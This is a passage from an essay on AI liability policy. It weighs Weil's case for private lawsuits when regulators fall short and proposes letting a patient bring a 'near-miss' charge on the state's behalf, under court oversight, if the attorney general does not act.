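Weil's other argument for private suits is that officials may fail to regulate AI adequately. He told AXRP he was very skeptical that Congress and regulators would produce rules that reliably make AI safe. This supports private plaintiffs more directly than his argument about information does, because a patient can sue without waiting for Congress to pass a bill or for an agency to hire experts. The near-miss charge itself would probably need a statute, though.

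The suits against OpenAI show that state officials are willing to take on a large AI company. They are weaker evidence that officials would pursue a remote risk of extinction, because a chatbot's harm to identifiable children is easier to explain to voters than a disaster that did not happen. An attorney general might also avoid a $20 million case with a low chance of success, particularly if the state depended on the developer.

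The patients do not need a share of the 80 billion dollars to guard against this. A legislature could give the attorney general the first right to seek the charge, then let a patient bring the case for the state if the attorney general did not act within, say, six months. The patient would receive a reward tied to the cost and difficulty of the case, and the rest would go where the legislature directed. The court would have to approve any settlement.

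An attorney general might have declined to sue because the evidence was poor, so the court should be able to dismiss a weak claim early. But it should require more than an official's statement that the case is inconvenient before dismissing it, since the government might want to protect the developer.
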